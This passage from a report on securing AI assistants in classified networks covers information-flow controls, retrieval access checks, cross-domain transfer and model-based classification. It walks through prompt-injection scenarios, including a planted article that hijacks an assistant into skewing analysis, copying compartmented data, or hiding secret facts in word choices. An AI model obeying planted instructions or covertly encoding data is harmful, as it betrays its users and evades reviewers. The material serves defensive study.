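FlowSeal, from Shim and colleagues, addresses a different attacker, who coaxes private facts out of the assistant in conversation. In one of their attacks, the attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared document, so that the disclosure doesn't look like an answer to a request. FlowSeal labels private records by owner and runs a check outside the model's conversation on every write or share. It cut leaks in that attack from 52.2% to 0.5%, and the assistant still completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. A language model still judges whether outgoing text reveals a protected record, but it doesn't see the attacker's conversation. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks FlowSeal is meant to stop, so an agency can't count these results as evidence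 that it protects against prompt injection.

### Where labels fail

The checks depend on accurate labels, and a letter that someone has saved in a shared folder may carry the wrong one. Costa's team marked as untrusted every data field that AgentDojo's attacks target, an advantage no agency has. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt similarly assume accurate labels when they require that copying text never removes its original author from the record.

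People also have to write the policies. CaMeL needs a policy function for each sensitive tool, and a mistake in one either blocks useful work or lets an attack through. Kolluri et al. think the trusted-action and permitted-flow rules are enough for most practical cases. If so, agencies could avoid writing most policies, but someone would still have to decide which tools are consequential and who may read which data.

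Information can also leak through an action that contains none of it. Suppose the assistant sends a standard reminder only to applicants whose confidential score is low. The text is public, but anyone who gets the reminder learns something about their score. Researchers call this an implicit flow. FIDES doesn't stop it, because doing so would mean banning almost every public action after the assistant has read anything confidential. SPA does track such flows by adding the label of each condition to the steps that depend on it. One of Shim's attacks similarly asks the assistant to tidy a list of true and false records, and the assistant reveals which are true by refusing to delete them.

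Under any of these designs, a letter can still cause the assistant to produce a false summary, such as one that omits the applicant's criminal conviction. The software could block anything derived from untrusted text from being displayed, but then the assistant couldn't summarise letters. If the summary were labelled untrusted, she would at least know to check the original.

Displaying an answer can also leak data, as in EchoLeak. Costa et al. treat replies to the user as harmless by default, though their design allows a check on them. SPA checks all displayed output and redacts what the policy forbids.

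These designs need tools whose inputs have a clear meaning, an assumption that Christodorescu and colleagues note in both CaMeL and FIDES. An agent that operates a screen receives screenshots, which can show an outsider's comment beside an agency record. The software has no separate fields to label and no recipient to check. It would have to label the whole screenshot untrusted, which blocks nearly everything, or check web requests instead, as ceLLMate does.

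### What the formal guarantees cover

| System | Property claimed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't add a step to the plan, and every tool call meets the policy | Which of the planned branches runs |
| FIDES | Every tool call meets the policy, and confidential data doesn't flow directly to public places | What an observer can infer from the choice or order of calls |
| SPA | Every step meets the policy, including steps that depend on a condition | Side channels beneath the software it trusts |
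| Conflux | Everyone who influenced an action had permission to take it | Messages, and whether recipients or amounts are safe |

Each property holds only if the labels or author records are accurate and no action avoids the check. The Conflux proof also requires the software to recheck permissions when it acts, in case they have changed. The FIDES proof assumes that the model always gives the same response to the same input. Real models don't, but the label check works the same way whatever the model writes.

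An assessor can check most of these conditions with ordinary methods, such as testing whether the email tool rejects a message built from an untrusted variable and whether an attachment keeps its label when the assistant saves it. These tests would support an AC-4 finding that doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

CaMeL, FIDES and SPA also label the user's request as trusted, so all three would give the same label to text planted in a link, as in SearchLeak, unless the surrounding software recorded where the text came from.

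## Need-to-know and compartments in retrieval systems

Flow checks limit what an assistant can do with text already in its context window. An agency can also filter the search results before they enter the window, removing files the user should not read. A hijacked model then cannot leak those files because it never receives them.

### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A security clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything at that level. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which federal classification rules still implemented in July 2026, sets three conditions for access. The person must be eligible, which a clearance records, and must have signed a nondisclosure agreement. She must also have a need-to-know, meaning she "requires access to specific classified information" to perform or assist in a lawful government function.

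A clearance applies to a person and can last for years, but need-to-know also depends on the information and the work, so it can end when that person changes assignments. Like AC-6, it ties access to a task.

A compartment is a more formal restriction, a named body of information with its own list of approved people. Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods, is protected this way. The order also allows special access programs, but only when the threat to the information is exceptional and the normal access criteria for its classification level aren't enough.

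Software can check levels and compartments by comparison. If L is a level and C a set of compartments, user u may open document d only if

L(d) ≤ L(u) and C(d) ⊆ C(u)

In an example with two invented compartments, CEDAR and MAPLE, an analyst with a Top Secret clearance and access only to CEDAR passes the test for a Secret CEDAR file but fails it for a Secret file that belongs to both. The formula does not include need-to-know, so someone has to decide who has a need to know and record the decision, for example as a list of the people assigned to a project.

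### How a retrieval system finds passages

Most retrieval systems follow the same steps:

1. Software cuts each document into passages.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The software stores the vectors in an index, with a link to each passage's text.
4. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns it into a vector q. The index returns the k passages whose vectors p give the largest products q · p.
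5. The software copies those passages into the context window.

*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes this kind of matching. None of the five steps takes account of who is asking.

In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) gave three invented departments 100 documents each and had users search for other departments' material 300 times. Without an access check, 98% to 100% of these searches returned at least one forbidden passage. With a check in the search service, none did.

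### Four places to check access

| Where the check happens | What a hijacked model can reach | What else can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Separate index per compartment | Passages in the indexes the user may search | Little, unless one account can read every index |
| Filter applied before ranking | Passages the user may read | The whole collection, to anyone who can read the shared index directly |
| Filter applied after ranking | Passages the user may read, often too few of them | Signs of hidden records, through timing and scores |
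| Instruction to the model | Everything the search returned | The same |

Separate indexes are the easiest to reason about. An analyst with access to two compartments searches both indexes, and the software merges the results. Files that belong to several compartments need a separate index for each combination, and ten compartments allow 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations, though most would be empty. *HONEYBEE* (2025) optimises the division of an index by role, seeking the fastest searches within a storage limit and a minimum recall (the share of the right passages that a search finds). Separate indexes suit compartments better than need-to-know, because compartments change slowly and need-to-know may change every week.

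In a shared index, the software can store access attributes beside each vector and rank only the passages the user may read. In Arceo and Narsing's test, this access check added about 19 milliseconds to answers that took several seconds. They also entered 90 prompts designed to trick the system into releasing other departments' documents. Between 62% and 80% of these prompts retrieved forbidden passages without the check and none did with it, because the check doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. The prompts were all direct injections, so the test didn't cover hostile text inside a permitted document. The check also has to run on the server, since a compromised client program could skip it.

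Filtering after ranking is simpler to add to an existing product, but the forbidden passages take up places in the results. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed and discarded the forbidden ones. Nothing leaked, but recall fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 10% with 1,000 and 0.2% with 50,000.

*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of retrieval defences, cites a much worse result, in which filtering after the search exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. The two studies may be counting different things, since unauthorized text can leave the index and pass through the application without the user seeing it.

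Late filtering can also leak the contents of records that it removes from the results. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that someone with an ordinary account could reconstruct hidden database rows from search times, and fragments of hidden documents from relevance scores. They tested widely used database and keyword-search software, not vector indexes, but many retrieval systems combine keyword and vector search. A hijacked agent that can write its own queries has much the same opportunity. When Espiritu and Cash reorganised the database index so that a search never touched other users' rows, the timing attack did no better than chance.

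### Why asking the model to withhold is not access control

A developer can instead put every passage in the context and tell the model not to reveal MAPLE material to users without MAPLE access. The model then acts as its own reference monitor, but it doesn't meet the conditions in AC-25, and the MAPLE material is already in its context.

Using a language model to decide who can see which material is unreliable even without an attacker. In *ARBITER* (2025), a model decided which roles could see which material and was right 85% of the time. Liu and colleagues note that a simple fixed filter scored higher on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken matches.

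Checking a model's output helps less than it appears to. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed any run of eight words matching a protected document. The filter stopped the models from copying long passages, but one model could still put the hidden facts in other words, so an attacker who asked it three questions in a row, adapting them to its answers, recovered 48.3% of those facts.

### Caches, shared memory and the vectors themselves

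A correct search filter protects only the text that goes through the search. Suppose the assistant saves answers for reuse. An analyst with CEDAR access asks a question, and a colleague without it later asks the same one. If the software returns the saved answer, the filter never runs. Arceo and Narsing list cached tool results and old conversation context among the ways data can cross boundaries, though they don't measure either. The agency could store the compartments of every source with the saved answer and check them against each new reader's access. A long conversation needs a similar check at each turn, because passages retrieved before an analyst lost access may still be in her context window.

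Some assistants also keep notes from earlier conversations and share them between users. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), searching such notes without considering who was asking put forbidden items in 82% of 100,000 contexts. Two designs that checked permission before ranking put none in 200,000 contexts. They retrieved as many permitted items as a filter applied after ranking, but the test had too few competing notes to produce the loss that Arceo and Narsing saw in large collections.

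The vectors are also sensitive, because an attacker can train a program to turn them back into text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tested an attack on a commercial OpenAI encoder, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of the health-related texts exactly, ignoring capitals and spacing, and 24.5% of the general ones. Whole passages are longer and presumably harder to recover word for word, but an attacker may want only a name or a number. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) reports a leakage rate above 80% for sensitive information in corporate emails, using a method that needs no separate training for each encoder.

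*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can in effect read the documents. An agency should therefore give the store the same classification and access list as the source documents. Encryption can reduce the exposure. Liu and colleagues cite a scheme that cut a text-recovery score from 83 to 12 while keeping the vectors searchable.

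Deleting a document may not remove its vector. According to a study that Liu and colleagues cite, deleted vectors in a common type of index stay recoverable until someone rebuilds the index. An agency that finds a Secret file on an unclassified network would have to rebuild the index as well as delete the file.

### Carrying labels down to the passage

A filter needs the classification level of each passage, and classified documents often already include it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classified National Security Information* (2010) requires authors to mark each portion, ordinarily a paragraph, as (TS), (S), (C) or (U). The document takes the highest level of any portion.

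Software that splits documents at a fixed length can lose portion marks. The mark appears at the start of a paragraph, so if the split falls in the middle, the second half has no mark. The software should split documents where portions begin and copy each mark into the index. A passage that covers several portions should take the highest level among them and all of their compartments.

Attribute-based access control then compares the passage's attributes with the user's. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the software lets a user read only resources that she owns or whose attributes match her roles, teams or projects. The user's attributes come from the organization's identity system. A "project" attribute is a reasonable stand-in for need-to-know if supervisors remove people when they leave the project.

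Labels also determine how the agency marks the assistant's answers. Under the federal rules, a page generated from a query should show its actual classification if the system can determine it. Otherwise, the page should carry the highest classification in the database and a warning that nobody may use it as a basis for classifying other documents. The drafters wrote this rule for databases, but it also fits retrieval assistants well. Without passage labels, a single Top Secret file in the index would require the assistant to mark every answer Top Secret.

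Old files are the hardest to handle because they may lack required markings. Under the executive order, information that someone has classified stays classified even without those markings, so software can't assume that an unmarked file is unclassified. The agency can leave unmarked files out of the index, treat them as classified at the highest level the system holds, or have a model predict their labels and accept some errors. Liu and colleagues cite work in which defences for one kind of retrieval remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

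A retrieval assistant can expose over-shared files even when its permission filter works perfectly. If someone once gave the whole agency access to a personnel folder, few employees may have come across it, but the assistant will retrieve its files whenever an employee's question matches them, because the permission check passes. An agency therefore has to review folder permissions before it indexes the folders.

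The Army took a narrower approach with Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about waivers and procedures. MeriTalk reported in November that the chatbot draws on a curated set of approved Army processes and guidance. If every recruiter may read all of that material, the system does not need to check need-to-know during retrieval, but this approach does not work for intelligence files.

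### When the answer is more sensitive than its sources

In the same MeriTalk report, Garrett Lee of Broadcom's security business described a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply chain information, equipment readiness data and deployment information, each with proper controls. If someone asks which units are most likely to face readiness problems in the next 60 days, the answer is an assessment of military weaknesses that no single source contained.

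Classification rules addressed the risk of combining unclassified items long before language models. Under the executive order, a compilation of unclassified items may be classified if together they reveal an additional association that meets the standard for classification and that the items don't reveal separately. The person preparing the document applies existing guidance if it covers the combination, but must refer a combination that reveals something new to an official with the authority to classify information for the first time. A language-model assistant would skip the referral unless someone built it in.

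Flow labels don't show when unclassified items become classified in combination, because the join of two unclassified labels is unclassified. Label tracking is usually too cautious, but here it marks the answer too low. The same happens when Secret sources support a Top Secret conclusion. The order's definition of a compilation doesn't cover that case because it includes only unclassified items.

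An agency can list known dangerous combinations in its classification guides and have software track which datasets each user has used. The software can then refuse access to the dataset that would complete a combination, or send the answer for review. This catches only the combinations someone has thought of. Lee's example combines four datasets, and a system with 40 datasets has 91,390 possible sets of four.

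Another problem arises when the user is allowed to read only some of the sources that bear on a question. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) lists three responses: refuse, answer from the permitted sources and explain the omission, or ask the user to narrow the question. The second is probably best for an ordinary business, but if a compartment's existence is sensitive, explaining the omission is itself a disclosure. The software should also check access before it offers the user a choice of projects to clarify a question, since the choices may include a name the user shouldn't know.

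### A planted document inside a compartment

Suppose a CEDAR analyst saves a foreign report in the CEDAR folder, and the report contains hostile instructions. This is the stored injection that NVIDIA describes. The access checks all pass because every reader of the folder may open the report. A small compartment limits the number of victims but does not protect the people inside it.

The attack can also cross compartments. Suppose the person who planted the text has access to CEDAR but not MAPLE, and an analyst with access to both asks a question that draws on both. The hijacked assistant could write MAPLE material into a note in the CEDAR folder, where the attacker can read it. The analyst is allowed to read all the material and write to that folder, so permission checks would pass. A flow rule would block the note because the note's label includes MAPLE and the folder's doesn't. The agency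 could also limit each session to one compartment, but then analysts with access to both couldn't use the assistant for the comparisons their job requires.

Defences that try to detect planted documents, like other filters, can fail against attacks designed with knowledge of the system. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, such attacks got up to about 96% of planted documents past the detectors. Of the 118 studies, 108 reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 let an attacker adjust each question based on earlier answers.

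Another method has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. If the search returns five passages and the majority decides, an attacker has to plant three of them. Some of these methods have a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only up to a fixed number of planted passages. Someone who can save one file in a folder can probably save several. Voting also suits questions with short answers better than requests for a summary.

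Access control can still help if the agency applies it to writing as well as reading. The agency can let only a few people add documents to the index, and label outside material as untrusted even after a cleared analyst has saved it. It can also log which passages went into each answer, so that when someone finds a planted report, the agency can warn everyone whose answers drew on it.

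## Moving low-side content to high-side models: cross-domain solutions and one-way transfer

The foreign report in the CEDAR folder came from outside the classified network, and someone had to bring it in. People can carry such material across on a disc or send it through a cross-domain solution, an approved system that moves information between networks of different classification levels or lets one person use several such networks.

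### Transfer, access and multilevel solutions

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) covers three types.

A transfer solution moves data from one network to another. Its filtering component, the guard, inspects each item and passes only what the agency's policy allows. Many transfer solutions also contain a data diode, hardware that carries signals in only one direction. A common kind has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light sensor at the other, so the receiving side has nothing to transmit with. Most network software expects a reply to each message, so a program on the sending side has to supply the replies. For two-way traffic, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends a physically separate path for each direction.

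An access solution lets a user use several networks from one device without moving data between them. An analyst can read a web page in one window and a Secret report in another, but she can't copy text from one to the other.

A multilevel system holds information of every classification in one place, labels each item, and enforces the labels. The Australian Cyber Security Centre notes that governments mostly keep separate networks because that is simpler. Multilevel systems are hard and expensive to secure, partly because the labels have to stay accurate for as long as the information exists.

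### Who approves a connection

A national office inside the NSA sets security requirements for cross-domain solutions and oversees their testing, according to the NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Its strategy, Raise the Bar, applies to every solution that protects US classified information and to those that companies sell abroad. De Silva's slides for a 2024 conference list the main requirements document as the 2021 baseline, in a version from July 2022. *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer*, from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells these products, describes the resulting designs as more rigorous but also more complex, with costs for customers. The NSA keeps the requirements on Intelink, a government network, so outsiders can't check whether they cover text aimed at language models.

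In June 2026, President Trump rescinded the 1990 directive on which the office partly rested. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), the NSA's director now sets cross-domain requirements through the Committee on National Security Systems and tests products for approval. The committee has about six months to review its existing policies and rescind or align them, so some rules may change by the end of the year.

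The Department of Defense adds its own process. An organization that wants to connect two networks should first use one of the department's existing shared services, if one fits. Otherwise it can deploy a product from an approved list, and it may propose a modified or new one only if nothing on the list is suitable. The authorizing official must then accept the risk to the system, and a department-level committee must separately approve the connection, because a weak one endangers every network it joins.

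Cross-domain connections are becoming easier to use. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes a new route for software teams at the Defense Information Systems Agency from Impact Level 5 to Impact Level 6, the grade for cloud services that hold information up to Secret. The route replaces manual steps such as burning CDs. Software usually includes documentation and comments, so a coding agent on the classified side would read text from the low side.

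### The AC-4 enhancements for transfer

NIST wrote several enhancements to AC-4 with these systems in mind. Open Security Architecture reproduces the text of the first three in the table.

| Enhancement | Requirement | Effect on a hostile sentence in an imported report |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4(7), one-way flow | Hardware enforces flow in one direction | Lets it in, but blocks a direct reply |
| AC-4(8), policy filters | Filters that the agency chooses decide what passes, and data that a filter can't process is blocked, stripped, modified or quarantined | Stops it only if a filter can recognise it |
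| AC-4(9), human review | People review the flows that the agency lists | Helps only if the list includes imports |
| AC-4(20), approved solutions | The agency uses approved products in approved configurations | Depends on what the product filters |
| AC-4(25), sanitization | The system cleans data that crosses between domains, to reduce malicious content, hidden data or spills | Removes code and keeps the sentence |

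None of the five is in the low, moderate or high baseline, so an agency has to add them itself or take them from an overlay. The Department of Defense's policy refers to an overlay for cross-domain systems that the national office's predecessor issued.

An assessor could find all five satisfied on a link that delivers hostile instructions to a model every day.

### Different checks for each direction

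Moving a news article onto a Secret network meets only one of the two conditions in the combined Bell-LaPadula and Biba test. The confidentiality condition, C(s) ≤ C(d), holds because the Secret network protects the article at least as well as the internet does, but the integrity condition, I(s) ≥ I(d), fails because the article is less trustworthy than the network's own records. Agencies import such articles anyway and rely on checks at the boundary to compensate.

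Those checks look mainly for malicious code. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the main threats as malicious content moving up, sensitive data leaking down, and malicious software that moves up to send data back down. Under Australia's government security manual, staff who import data by hand must have it scanned for malicious and active content, while a trusted person should review and authorize anything leaving a Secret or Top Secret system (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The US policy is similarly uneven in that it defines "reliable human review" as a knowledgeable person's check of information moving from high to low, and has no matching term for the other direction.

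This division of work made sense when only people read the imports. Text could persuade an analyst but couldn't take over a computer as a macro could, and analysts are trained to distrust what they read. The US policy and the Australian guide both predate the term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, according to David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

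### Why sanitization keeps the hostile sentence

Virus scanners, which check files for known threats, miss new attacks and need regular updates that are hard to deliver to an isolated network, according to a vendor's brochure, *Secure UK government networks & systems*. Everfox, which sells an alternative, adds that a scanner thorough enough to inspect every part of a PDF becomes complicated, and an attacker may find a flaw in the scanner itself.

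File sanitization avoids having to recognise the threat. For a word-processor document, it might work like this:

1. Software on the low side opens the file and extracts the parts the agency wants, such as words, headings, tables and images.
2. It writes them in a simple format that has no way to express a macro or an embedded program.
3. A small program checks that the result follows the simple format exactly, and the original stays behind.
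4. Software on the high side builds a new document from the checked parts.

A macro doesn't survive, even one that nobody has seen before, because the software never copies it.

Now let T(f) be the text of a file f, and let S(f) be the rebuilt file. The analyst wants the report's words, so a useful sanitizer has to satisfy

T(S(f)) = T(f)

The language model receives only the text, so if the original file's text would have hijacked the model, the rebuilt file's text would too. A sanitizer that changed enough words to prevent this would also change the report's content.

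Sanitization helps with text that a person can't see, such as text in hidden layers and file properties. If the software keeps only what appears on the printed page, the analyst and the model at least read the same words.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises agencies to limit the types of data that may cross between domains, because confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex. That advice works well for messages with fixed fields, such as a ship's identifier, position and time. It works less well for plain text, which is the most dangerous type for a language model because any instruction can be written in it. Plain text would still count as one of the simplest types, since a few lines of code can check its characters.

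### A planted report on a Secret network

Suppose an attacker publishes an article about a foreign port on a website that US analysts follow.

1. Collection software on an unclassified network saves the article.
2. The transfer solution scans the file, rebuilds it and sends it through a diode.
3. Software on the Secret network adds it to a library of open-source reporting.
4. A week later, an analyst asks her assistant what has changed at the port. The search returns the article along with several Secret reports, and the model follows the instructions in the article.

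The assistant can search Secret files, write to shared folders, send mail on the network and draft reports.

The assistant could still put Secret data into a web address, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, but the diode would keep the request from leaving the high side. The attacker also can't adapt further instructions to what the assistant finds, as Varonis did in Reprompt, or see which attempts fail. The attacks that Nasr and colleagues designed against published defences relied on that kind of feedback.

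The attacker can, however, test his attacks on the internet against a similar model. CAISI's attacks worked in settings they weren't designed for, so this testing might be enough. He can also publish many articles to raise the chance that one works.

Injected instructions in a planted article could skew the assistant's analysis by making it leave Secret reports out of its answer or describe them as unreliable. The analyst can discount the article's own misleading claims because of where it came from, but she may not notice that the article has affected how the assistant presents everything else it retrieved. An attacker who wants her to overlook a shipment can succeed without tools or a reply.

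If the assistant can edit records or file requests, it could wrongly change the port's entry in a database or cancel a request for satellite images. It could also send mail in the analyst's name to colleagues who have no reason to doubt it.

**Movement inside the network.** The assistant could copy material from one compartment to another. It could also save the attacker's instructions in a new document under the analyst's name. The next assistant to retrieve that document would receive the instructions as part of a Secret report by a cleared author, with no sign that they came from a website.

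People on Secret networks write documents for release at lower classification levels, such as warnings to allies or public statements. A hijacked assistant that drafts one could include a Secret fact. A reviewer who knows the subject would probably catch a fact stated plainly, but not one encoded in the choice of words. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data, and that a cross-domain solution can only reduce how much hidden data gets through.

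A harmful leak may need only a few bits. The Earth's surface is about 510 million square kilometres, or 5.1 × 10¹⁰ squares 100 metres on each side. Identifying one of them takes log₂(5.1 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits, so 36 choices between two equally natural wordings could reveal a unit's location. In practice, the model would have to encode the location accurately, the attacker would have to obtain the released text, and any editor who reworded a few sentences would damage the message. The risk is much smaller than EchoLeak's, but a reviewer can't rule it out by reading the draft.

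The released text could also contain injected instructions. An ally's assistant may trust a US government warning more than the website the instructions came from.

### How far isolation prevents theft

Isolation is a strong defence against theft. If nothing on the high side can affect what an attacker sees, he sees the same thing whatever the Secret files contain, so he learns nothing from them. This property is called noninterference. It holds even if he controls the model completely, and unlike the protections in FIDES and CaMeL, it doesn't depend on accurate labels or well-written policies. An assessor can check a diode by examining it, without predicting a model's behaviour.

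But the argument holds only if the whole network has no route back, and a diode secures only one link. The Secret network also has guards that pass data down, connections to allies, and staff who carry removable media. Department of Defense policy allows designated people to move data on such media with a senior officer's approval. The policy also defines "chaining", in which a network connects through a filtering device to a less classified one, which connects to others. Each connection may be sound even if the full path reaches a network nobody meant to connect. HSToday's *Information Dominance in the AI Era*, an opinion piece that promotes the technology, says preventing reverse flow has always been "the key constraint" in cross-domain transfer. Agencies accept a small, reviewed downward flow because without it no order or warning could leave the network.

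In the blog post *IL5/6 won’t save you*, F5, which sells application security, goes further and argues that even a read-only model on one of these protected networks can leak information or ignore policy. F5 is right that a model can ignore policy at either impact level, but the risk of leaks depends on the network. At Impact Level 5, data could leave through the unclassified network's internet gateways. At Impact Level 6, an outsider could get the data only through a released product, an insider or a badly configured link.

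Approving officials should therefore treat one-way transfer as strong protection for confidentiality and almost no protection for integrity. The weak integrity protection matters a great deal when the assistant's output goes straight into a targeting database or an order, where a false entry could do more harm than a stolen file. It matters less when an analyst uses the assistant to find reports that she then reads herself.

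### Designs that add protection

Department of Defense policy requires correct classification marks on transferred information, but a (U) mark on an unclassified article doesn't show that a stranger wrote it. The agency needs a second label that stays with the article through the transfer, records its source, and gives it the lowest integrity level.

Sanitization makes this harder because it discards most of the file's properties, perhaps including the label. The transfer software should attach the label after rebuilding the file and sign it, so that high-side software can detect changes. The high-side index then stores the label with each passage, and a system such as FIDES can refuse to send mail or edit records once the assistant has read a labeled passage. Anything the assistant writes afterwards has to inherit the label, or the instructions saved under the analyst's name would pass as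 hers.

NIST's discussion of AC-4, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces, calls for "trustworthy regrading mechanisms" to change labels. A poor mechanism would raise the article's integrity label merely because the article is now on a Secret network. A strict one leads to label creep, and the assistant would soon refuse most actions for analysts who work mainly from imported reports.

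The agency could place a model without tools on the low side, before the diode, and have it fill in fixed fields from each article, such as the date, the port and the number of ships. The guard checks each field's format, and no sentences cross. A hijacked model would have no Secret files to search and no tools to call, so the worst it could do is supply false values. The analyst loses any information that doesn't fit the fields. She also can't ask the model a new question without sending it to the low side, where the question might reveal her interests.

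The agency could instead run the reader on the Secret network and let it see only imported text, like the quarantined model in Willison's pattern. The reader can then answer new questions without revealing them outside that network. The analyst should read the answers herself, because passing them as free text to an assistant with tools would also pass on any injected instructions they contain.

**Access instead of transfer.** With an access solution, the analyst can use an ordinary assistant on the unclassified network and read its answers in a separate window. Hostile text then stays on the low side unless she retypes it. She has to compare the answers with the Secret reports herself and still avoid typing anything sensitive into the low-side window.

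An assistant that drafts an unclassified product should work in a separate session containing only material already cleared for release. It can't encode a Secret fact in its wording if no Secret file has entered its context window. Ordinary software can enforce this by checking the classification of every passage before it enters the session. The method doesn't suit a product meant to release a newly declassified conclusion, unless a person writes that conclusion first.

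The NCSC's newer approach could accommodate most of these designs. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) treats cross-domain security as managing risk along an entire data flow, rather than as a single appliance between two networks. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves, and reports that the NCSC is retiring its older import and export patterns. Labeling the source and reading the content with a model that has no tools could both be stages in such a pipeline.

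An agency could also extend AC-4(9) to imports and have people read each one before transfer. At three minutes each, 2,000 articles a day would take 100 hours, the work of about 13 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would have to spot instructions written to look ordinary, like those in the EchoLeak email.

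## Language models as inspection and redaction filters in guards

Reading every document takes just as much work when text leaves a Secret network, and agencies already do a good deal of that reading. Before a document can move to a less classified network, someone has to find and remove anything that recipients there aren't allowed to see. Language models can process text quickly, and the State Department and the Pentagon have begun using AI models for parts of related work. A guard could use a language model in the same way.

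### Keyword lists, format checks and release officers

A guard usually checks a file's format and classification marks, then checks its words against a list of terms that must not cross, such as code names. A release officer who knows the subject also reads the document.

Format checks reveal little about prose entering or leaving the network, and keyword lists can't account for context. In a 2024 Federal News Network report, J.D. Smith, a Pentagon records official, gave the example of "kiloton", which is harmless in an Agriculture Department document about grain but sensitive in one about nuclear weapons.

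Missed violations are worse than false alarms. Suppose it is Secret that a ship sails on Thursday. A newsletter that tells the crew's families to finish errands by Wednesday reveals the date without using any word on the filter's list. Adding words to the list would block more harmless documents and still miss the newsletter.

An officer who knew the sailing date would probably catch it. But reviewing 10,000 documents a day at three minutes each would take 500 hours, the work of more than 60 people.

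A language model might also recognise the hint, because it can compare meanings as well as words. Smith said a research project with the University of Maryland had shown that current models can learn distinctions like the one about kilotons. But to catch the newsletter, the model needs the sailing date or a rule that covers it, so the agency has to give it the classification guide and perhaps the secret facts. Any explanation the model writes for holding a document must then stay on the high side.

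### The State Department's declassification pilot

The longest-running federal trial concerns old diplomatic cables. Under the executive order on classification, permanently valuable records are automatically declassified after 25 years unless a review finds a reason to exempt them. In 2022 the State Department trained a model to sort cables, not write text, using its reviewers' past decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996. It then tested the model on cables from 1997.

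The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1, and the department could declassify those scoring 0.1 or lower, according to Information Today. The remaining cables either contained information to protect or went to a person because the model couldn't classify them. Reviewers also checked a sample of the decisions the model was confident about, and the department could retrain it if they disagreed with enough of them, FedScoop reported.

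On more than 78,000 cables, the State Department's model matched human reviewers 97% to 99% of the time and cut staff hours by at least 60%, according to FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning*. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables, and the department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reports an 80% reduction in human review.

The agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because reviewers declassify the vast majority of cables, according to a department official quoted by Government Executive (2023). If they released 95%, a program that released everything would agree with them 95% of the time. The rate also combines cables wrongly released with cables wrongly withheld, though only wrongful releases threaten secrecy. Federal News Network reported that the same official attributed some of the 3% disagreement to poor data.

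Declassification is also easier than guarding a live network, because most secrets lose value in 25 years and cables from 1997 were not written to fool a model built in 2022.

Intelligence agencies have also used AI on old files. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said in June 2025 that AI had sped up the release of files on the Kennedy assassinations. The Independent quoted her as saying that people had previously looked at every page.

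### The Pentagon's 180-day order

In a memorandum dated 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to carry out a small deployment of automated classification for current information within 180 days, by 3 April 2027. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the Air Force secretary will run the pilot using the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the rollout was under way.

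If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, in which an official decides for the first time that something is secret. The reference could be a register of officials' decisions or software that makes them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) notes that only designated officials have had the authority to make these decisions. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models it would use.

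Speed is one of the main aims of automating classification. In an August request to industry, the Air Force said that manual classification keeps the department from sharing data fast enough, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification. He also warned that it could produce errors faster, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from many declassified items.

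ACME is not a guard, but guards check classification marks. If a model marks a Secret paragraph as unclassified, the paragraph will pass the guard's check of the mark, which removes one barrier to release before any filter reads the text.

### Accuracy on classification levels

Published tests on government documents vary widely. In a 2025 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification*, Gelbard and Hamilton trained models on declassified documents to predict their original classification level. The best approach found over 70% of the Top Secret documents. They caution that they had little training data and that the human labels may be wrong.

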